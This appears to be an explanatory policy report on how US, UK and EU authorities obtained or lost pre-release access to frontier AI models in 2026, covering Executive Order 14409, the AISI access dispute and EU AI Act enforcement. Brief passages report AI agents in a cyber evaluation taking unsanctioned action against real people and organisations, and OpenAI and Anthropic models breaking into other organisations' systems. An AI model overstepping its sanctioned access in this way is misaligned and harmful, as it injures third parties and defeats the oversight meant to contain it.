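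The draft would have asked developers to give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported "at least 90 days", but Gizmodo had a copy of the draft, so its wording is probably more reliable. CyberScoop reported that the scheme was already voluntary at that stage. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, named Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, among those who objected. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft.

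Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. It gave the objectors a shorter delay and let security officials keep their classified government review. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) compared the two versions and found that the window had shrunk to 30 days but the core design had survived.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with frontier models in section 3. The section gives three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA is the country's signals intelligence agency and part of the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. CISA protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.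 The three must consult other officials, whose parts differ:

| Body | Designing the review | Deciding whether a model is covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint responsibility | Its director decides |
| CISA | Joint responsibility | Advises |
| Treasury | Joint responsibility | No named role |
| National Cyber Director, a White House post | Advises | Advises |
| The president's assistant for science and technology | Advises | Advises |
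| NIST, the centre's parent body | Advises | No named role |

Clause 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Only cyber capabilities count, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The centre's own agreements would still cover it.

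According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), classifying the benchmark means that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, although it normally can for a federal standard. Foreign developers might also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

Under the voluntary framework in clause 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access "for a period of up to 30 days" and then help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model early. The order gives critical infrastructure as a reason for early access, and elsewhere tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models where appropriate.

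The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those trusted partners, which may be some time before the public gets it. The framework's wording is "up to" 30 days, so a company could offer fewer. Thirty days include about 21 working days, roughly the period suggested in the EU's Code of Practice. The abandoned draft would have allowed roughly three times as long, enough time for testers to design new tests.

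The same clause makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure, but leaves the agencies and companies to set the terms. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers.

Clause 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing new models. The order also contains no procedure for a model that scores alarmingly high on the benchmark. The agencies can tell the developer what they found and help decide which hospitals and banks get the model first, but section 3 gives them no power to postpone a release. But the disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority other laws give federal departments.

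The White House said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, IAPP reported. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Fortune that the order was imperfect but a step in the right direction, and he welcomed that it was voluntary. The Congressional Research Service said gaps could open if major developers declined to take part, the agencies defined covered models narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks.

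### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the deadline, a White House official told Semafor. On 4 August the White House went through it with the companies. The White House decided to share the details only with participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The AI Now Institute listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

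What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended or heard about those meetings and then spoke to Axios. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
- Open models are outside the review, and the framework says that nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
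- During the 30 days the model stays in a high-security environment. The framework limits which employees can use it and requires detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release.

Asking for near-final versions avoids testing a model that later changes, but it also puts the tests at the point when the company has the most to lose from a delay. Excluding open models is harder to defend on security grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards to it after release, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded, so testing before release would be more useful for open models.

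CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still had not released the framework, more than a month after the briefing. The press coverage mentions no model that the NSA has designated and no case in which a review changed a launch. Semafor's sources expected the framework to mirror evaluations that were already under way. If they were right, it may have changed who supervises the testing more than the testing itself.

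Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a published test would show attackers what works and, as AISI fears for its own methods, let developers game it. That reasoning doesn't extend to the definitions, the timetable or the rules for choosing trusted partners, none of which would help a hacker. The Next Web argued that secret thresholds and a 30-day preview together amount in practice to a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge. Nolan (2026) reported critics' fear that Washington was quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Smaller developers have the most reason to worry about that, because they may have to decide whether to join the scheme without seeing its terms.

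### The centre's money, leaders and reports

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House asked the director, a former Anthropic researcher who had started only days earlier, to resign. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Wall Street Journal story. His successor resigned after a few months. This was evidently Chris Fall, who spoke for the centre when it announced the May agreements. The head of NIST has also served as acting director since then.

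In June, the week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

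The halt was not complete, however. NIST's web page for the centre, now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the halt began. Officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model, or may have wanted silence only about American ones. Neither explanation is confirmed, and the White House did not respond to the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

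The centre was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on 29 September he signed an order titled *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The centre's tasks are almost the same as those Lutnick listed in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include leading unclassified evaluations for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so on paper the NSA has not taken over the centre's testing.

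Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or play down unwelcome findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said that treating model safety as a national-security matter favours secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country needs verifiable evidence, not just faith in institutions, before it accepts AI's high-stakes outputs.

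Supporters of the arrangement reply that a centre close to Trump would gain prominence and perhaps money, and it is short of both. Security agencies also know things about cyberattacks that a civilian laboratory doesn't. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in model evaluation, and after Mythos they had a good case.

But that case doesn't require the civilian testers to stay silent. AISI has a former GCHQ officer as interim director and still publishes findings that embarrass named developers. Washington could presumably have given the NSA the classified questions and let the centre keep reporting on the rest. The arrangement it chose also depends heavily on individuals. In November the White House replaced Cairncross, who had put the June order into effect. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*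 cites a person familiar with the change, who said he was replaced because Trump thought he lacked the credentials for the job.

### The accord of September 2026

On the same day as the "super intelligence" order, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

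The accord gained dates on 3 December, when officials met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces how it will put controls in place to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
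- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

Companies arrange these checks themselves, and none of the milestones involves a government tester. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would have if the largest companies ran their own evaluations or hired outsiders to run them. An auditor paid by the company can investigate more deeply and for longer than the centre can, but the company can also limit the auditor's access or end its contract. A month before the December meeting, the administration still had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

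### Why companies take part

The public record shows that the government has several ways to help or hurt a developer, but it contains much less evidence about whether companies give access because of them.

Procurement is the most ordinary of them. In August Defense One reported that technology companies were pitching safety ideas to the White House "to keep federal contracts flowing" (summary to Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In March 2026 the centre itself began working on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Executive Order 14409 does not make contracts conditional on access. A company could still reasonably suppose that refusing a test could hurt its sales, though this is an inference.

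Export rules are a stronger threat, and the administration has shown it will use them. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, Anthropic disabled its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had barred the company from giving any foreign national access, including those living in the United States. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often done this with chips bound for China, but Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

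So the government can stop a model quickly and without publishing its reasons, regardless of clause 3(c). But the order is not evidence that it punishes companies for refusing tests, because Anthropic had been a testing partner since 2024. Anthropic understood the order to concern ways of getting round its models' safeguards, which it considered minor and common to other models. Some observers suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had already designated it a supply-chain risk in February. Cooperation with the centre did not protect Anthropic, but another developer might still prefer officials to learn of a weakness before release, when the company can fix it quietly.

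The evidence that companies cooperate to avoid a statute comes mostly from timing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the 2024 agreements came during a growing push for regulation, which included a controversial California bill. Proposals for mandatory testing have been before Congress in 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House has considered turning the September accord into binding rules. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have called the administration too deferential to technology companies. Ropes & Gray expects pressure even without a new law, because voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard by which others judge a company.

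Some developers also seem to want the tests. In June 2026 OpenAI called for more resources and responsibilities for the centre, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the centre's ability to do sophisticated testing. OpenAI may value the findings. It may also prefer a civilian centre it has dealt with since 2024 to security officials, who analysts told the Journal might judge a model risky and slow its release.

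## Washington's request to keep new models from British testers

AISI depends on American companies for most of the closed models it tests, and in 2026 the American government began to control who else could have those models. In September, AISI did not get to test a major Anthropic model before its release. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. By mid-October, a British minister had said that AISI was testing the latest models. This looks like strong evidence that a government can limit foreign testers' access to models made by its own companies, though much of it comes from anonymous sources.

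### Earlier limits on foreign access

On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals its newest models. The House of Lords discussed the order four days later. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a minister said AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. A peer complained that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes' notice. Early access had let AISI look for risks, but it did not protect British users from losing the models afterwards.

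The order didn't block AISI's access for long. In late July AISI was running Mythos 5 with the developer's cyber filters switched off, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The department may have lifted the restriction by then or made an exception for a government tester.

Later in June, two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Gold reported in CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that OpenAI agreed.

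In August CNBC reported, again from unnamed sources, that the administration was deciding which organisations could join the two companies' early-access programmes. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. So by the end of the summer both companies were used to asking Washington before giving an outsider a powerful model. Although AISI was a tester rather than a customer, it was part of a foreign government.

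### Mythos 5.1 and the letter to Parliament

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but AISI did not get the model. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners, including international ones (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

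This was the first known time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model since regular testing began. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* described it as the first time ever, which is probably wrong, since Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without sharing it with AISI. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

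AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote it in September, probably mid-month. On 7 September, Byrne had complained that AISI took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting, and had demanded a reply by the 15th (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete's letter may have been that reply.

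De Zoete wrote that Anthropic made clear when it released the model that nobody outside the United States had it. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. Both accounts can be true, because Anthropic could have told AISI who had the model without saying why.

The letter was otherwise reassuring. De Zoete said AISI spoke to Anthropic and other companies daily and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But he claimed only that AISI's relationships allowed it to test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint quotes him. In September, that range did not include the most important model.

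### The reported request

Politico published its story on Thursday 24 September, two days after the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York. According to a Reuters story carried by CNA, Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The official said the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. Asked why, the official said "they're American companies" and called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

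A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. This official was also unnamed, but the confirmation makes the story much more credible because it came from the government that stood to lose access. Nobody has published the request itself. Both companies refused to discuss the story, and the White House did not reply to reporters, according to Stan.

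On the record, the British government neither confirmed nor denied the request. It said only that AISI "continues to work closely" with the American government and the leading companies, "including OpenAI and Anthropic". In private, British officials played down the request's likely effect.

The original sources described a request to two companies about one institute, with no penalty for refusing. Some later accounts made it sound stronger. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* called it a ban, and Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the administration had blocked access for any testing body outside the United States. The companies still had reason to take the request seriously. Enikos' *ΗΠΑ* cites Politico as saying that they had to choose between withholding models from AISI and risking the White House's displeasure. In June, that displeasure had quickly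 led to Anthropic's products being taken off the market.

It is also unclear when the White House made the request and which models it covered. ITPro linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but all three had launched on 22 September, before Politico's story appeared. Politico wrote that Anthropic seemed to have complied by withholding Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's statement that it was coordinating foreign access with the government supports this, but doesn't prove that a request about AISI came before 1 September.

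### Was it the policy for every model?

The official's claim about "every new frontier model" could be true even though AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, if American officials reviewed the model first and OpenAI then gave it to AISI with time left before release. The policy the official described concerns who tests first, so AISI could in principle test every American model before release without breaching it. Neither government has said when it received Astra, so outsiders cannot check whether American officials reviewed it first.

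The word "every" is still hard to defend. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and passed its results to the Americans, but Biden was president then, and the official presumably meant the Trump administration. That administration had no framework for reviewing models until August 2026. At a briefing in late June, OpenAI executives said the promised voluntary process did not yet exist, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. If the GPT-5.6 request was the first of its kind, the policy was probably no more than a few months old when the official described it.

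The request may even have come after AISI's test of Astra. In that case, OpenAI would have had no request to follow when it shared the model, but neither would Anthropic when it withheld Mythos 5.1 at almost the same time. The June export order could explain Anthropic's decision, because it gave Anthropic more reason than OpenAI to clear foreign access with Washington first.

### What happens to a 30-day window

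A rule that American reviewers go first can end AISI's pre-deployment access without anyone forbidding it. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, a developer can give the US government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before trusted partners receive it. There is no public information on how long the American reviews take or whether the September request relied on this window, so the figures below are only illustrative. They assume that the developer allows the full 30 days, the Americans begin on the first day, and AISI may start only when they have finished.

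| Length of American review | Days left for AISI | Working days, roughly | What AISI could fit in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 | 14 | A light or standard test |
| 20 days | 10 | 7 | A light test, or a short standard one |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | Nothing before release |

The elevated tests that AISI reserves for the most worrying models take several weeks, so even the 10-day review would probably be too short for them. The EU's Code of Practice suggests 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, which AISI would get only if the Americans finished in two days.

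Any delay in passing the model on would reduce AISI's testing time, as would a shorter window, which the order's wording allows. If a developer offered the US government 15 days and it used 10 before passing the model on, AISI would have five. That would be enough to run a light test, but probably not to check the results and tell the company about them.

The official's stated reason, securing American systems, could lengthen the wait further, because that work may take longer than testing a model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October that a government monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. If American agencies needed eight days for repairs after a 10-day review, AISI would have 12 days left to test the model before release. If they needed 50, the developer would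 release the model 30 days before the repairs were finished.

The delay would be greatest for the most capable models, which American officials would presumably want to study longest and which AISI also needs the most time to test. A developer could give AISI more time by postponing the release, though that costs money. Giving the model to trusted partners well before the public might also help. The simplest solution would be for both governments to test at the same time, as they did in 2024 with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a rule that puts American review first prevents this.

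### AISI's own pause

A separate interruption, in which Washington had no part, began after AISI discovered on 28 July that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It then began tightening control of internet access during tests and building monitoring that could block an agent's actions as they happened.

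On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes "and the work that remains". By then it had probably resumed most of the affected work, with some repairs unfinished. The pause was never complete, since AISI tested Astra before its September release and published findings on 28 September.

The two interruptions overlapped in September, so a lack of new British cyber results from those weeks would not show that American companies had stopped sharing models. During its own pause, AISI had models that it chose not to run, whereas it never received Mythos 5.1 before release. No published account connects AISI's incident with the White House's request.

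### How access came back

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again share models with AISI without offending the White House. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

In a speech at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said British officials had worked with the American government and the laboratories over several weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By saying "retain", he avoided admitting that Britain had lost any access. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

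The Telegraph credited the change to lobbying by Narayan. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he pointed to talks at the UN General Assembly and to a meeting King Charles had held with AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland, which he said had brought ministers and executives together. These explanations come from the British side, which had an interest in presenting the outcome as a diplomatic success. They may be right, since the change followed several weeks of high-level contact.

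The Americans may instead have finished reviewing the models, in which case AISI got them when it was due to under the official's policy. Or the White House may have become more favourable to safety work in general. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Without an American account, it is impossible to tell how much the British lobbying mattered. No one has published an explanation in which AISI's technical skill changed minds in Washington.

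The evidence on which models AISI can now test is incomplete. Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon, a model from Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The Tribune paraphrased him as saying that the testing would take place before Google released the model more widely, so some users may already have had it.

The best evidence about OpenAI comes from its mid-November release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The company said that AISI had tested an earlier version before the launch, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI published results for the model on 1 December and said it planned to run the same test on other companies' models, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. No source names an Anthropic model that AISI has tested before release since October,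 or says that AISI has received Mythos 5.1.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only | On the record: Anthropic, quoted by Stan |
| September | AISI's director tells MPs that AISI did not get the model | On the record: his letter, quoted by ITPro |
| Unknown, reported 24 September | White House office asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models | Unnamed: an American official and another person, then a British official |
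| Reported 11 October | Administration reverses the request | The Telegraph; no American confirmation |
| 12 October | AISI is testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon | On the record: Narayan, quoted by The Indian Express |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra after AISI has tested a version of it | On the record: OpenAI, relayed by TRT Haber |
| 1 December | AISI publishes its results for the model | On the record: AISI, quoted by The Jakarta Post |

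### Does Britain have a written guarantee?

Neither government has published a signed commitment on access to the models. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the arrangement would last, he said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He did not mention a signed commitment from Washington, which suggests he may not have had one.

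Britain's written agreements, including the joint-testing deal AISI made with its American counterpart in April 2024, didn't prevent the interruption. In July 2026, two months before the reported request became public, the two bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. The request came from a White House office with authority that the American testers lacked. AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so OpenAI and Anthropic could comply with the request without breaking any law.

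The reversal, as The Telegraph described it, removes an American objection, but AISI still needs the developer to agree to share a model and the White House not to object again. The White House replaced the National Cyber Director in November, and his successor could repeat the request.

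## The European Union: a legal power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. It must generally wait until the developer puts the model on the European market, and by then Britain's AISI has often finished its first tests. In 2026 the EU's testers waited months for Anthropic's Mythos, which AISI had tested before its release. However, Britain has no written guarantee that American developers will keep sharing their models.

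### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office could engage with developers only informally for the first year. It can now request information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), request corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

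| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the documents that the Act makes developers keep, and any other information it needs | To check compliance, or when its panel of scientific advisers justifies a request |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | When the answers under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU |
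| 93 | Request compliance, steps to reduce a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | When "necessary and appropriate"; for steps to reduce a risk, only after an evaluation has raised serious concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer | After an intentional or negligent breach of the rules, or a failure to provide information, access or a requested measure |

Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) quotes a list that includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

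Lawfare describes the powers as an escalating sequence. The AI Office has to ask for information before it evaluates a model for compliance, but it can skip that step when investigating a systemic risk, once it has consulted the AI Board, where the member states sit. Article 93 uses the word "requests" even for a recall, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover would therefore risk a fine of up to €600 million. Refusing access is enough for a fine, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

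Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the Commission set out what this could include in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August. Testers may get the weights, the servers that run the model and the same access as the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the testers do.

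On paper, this access is deeper than any AISI is known to have, since the companies refused to give Britain the weights in 2023. But the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a routine compliance check probably wouldn't justify demanding the weights. The Commission must also consider any contract an outside expert has had with a developer in the previous 12 months, which could count against some of the most experienced private evaluators, because they work for the same few companies.

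### Can the AI Office test a model before its release?

No article expressly lets the AI Office test a model before its developer places it on the EU market. Article 92 covers "general-purpose" models, and the Act's definition of that term excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" (Open Future, 2025). The European Commission explains that the rules apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is located.

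Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's answers on enforcement. The AI Office may therefore learn of a model months before its release and start asking about it, but the notification doesn't give the office a copy to test.

Internal use may also bring a model under the Act. A developer can count as having placed a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for purely internal processes, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A company that used its newest model to work on its own code might therefore come under the Act before selling anything. It is less clear whether the Act would apply to work done entirely in California.

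In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order a developer to keep a model off the market. The Commission needs a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, so it can't use the order just to examine a model before release.

Some EU lawmakers and the Commission disagree about whether the Act's rules apply while a model is still being developed. In October, The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, had warned that the rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission could enforce them "starting from the testing phase" if a developer lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. Even if Regnier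 is right, his argument covers accidents during testing and doesn't give the AI Office a right to test every new model before release, which AISI tries to do by agreement.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice partly fills this gap with documents. Under its safety and security chapter, a signatory gives the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will identify and limit systemic risks. It must also send a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The AI Office can read about the developer's tests around the time of release, but the Code does not give it a copy of the model to test. The chapter also calls for independent evaluations, but the developer engages the evaluators.

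The framework has to name who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of this one commitment, came out on 28 October, nearly three months after enforcement began. It includes a detailed checklist because the commitment's wording needed clarification.

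Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when those are not enough. It first used these powers within a month of getting them. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates the first requests for information to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must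 be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on the 26th.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received questions. She did not name them. The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

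It is uncertain how binding these first requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Euractiv reported that a company that did not reply would risk a fine only after a second request. Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine, so the Commission may have chosen a more lenient procedure than the Act requires.

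In October Virkkunen said publicly that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. She was probably referring to the August requests, since the subjects match. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reported that the requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organisations' systems. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

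The incidents happened during the companies' own tests, where the Act's reach is most doubtful. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend in such cases. If the companies' formal answers are also inadequate, and the Act does apply, Article 92 would let the AI Office demand access to the models. By early December there was no public record that it had done so, or that the Commission had fined any developer under these rules.

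### Who would do the testing

The AI Office had about 125 staff in early October, The New Indian Express reported. The Commission had announced 38 extra staff on 31 July, just before enforcement began. AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, but the AI Office's total is not comparable because it also includes people who work on copyright, guidance and other parts of the Act. There seems to be no public figure for how many of the 125 can test a model.

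The AI Office has also appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Benifei told AFP that the office's staffing was nowhere near enough for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, agreed that it needed "far more people and technical expertise". A regulator can do little with a legal right to a model's weights unless its staff know how to use them.

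### Five months of talks about Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the AI Office had no enforcement powers. AISI tested the model and published its findings within a week. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, and only Germany's said it had opened talks with Anthropic. The German agency had learned how the model worked but hadn't tested it. The Commission didn't answer when asked whether the AI Office had access.

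By 11 May the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times and still had no access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked, but the Commission hadn't decided which EU body would receive it.

In late May Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides then had to agree on terms, including how far Anthropic could see into European systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Washington's June restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks further.

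On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). This was three months after selected partners got the model. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also withheld from AISI. On 11 September BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

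| Model, 2026 | AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Tested while Anthropic withheld it from the public | No access reported by 11 May |
| Mythos 5, June | Early access, according to a British minister | ENISA testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, September | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tested before release | ENISA testing by 11 September |
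| Gemini 4 Argon, October | Testing by 12 October | No public record |
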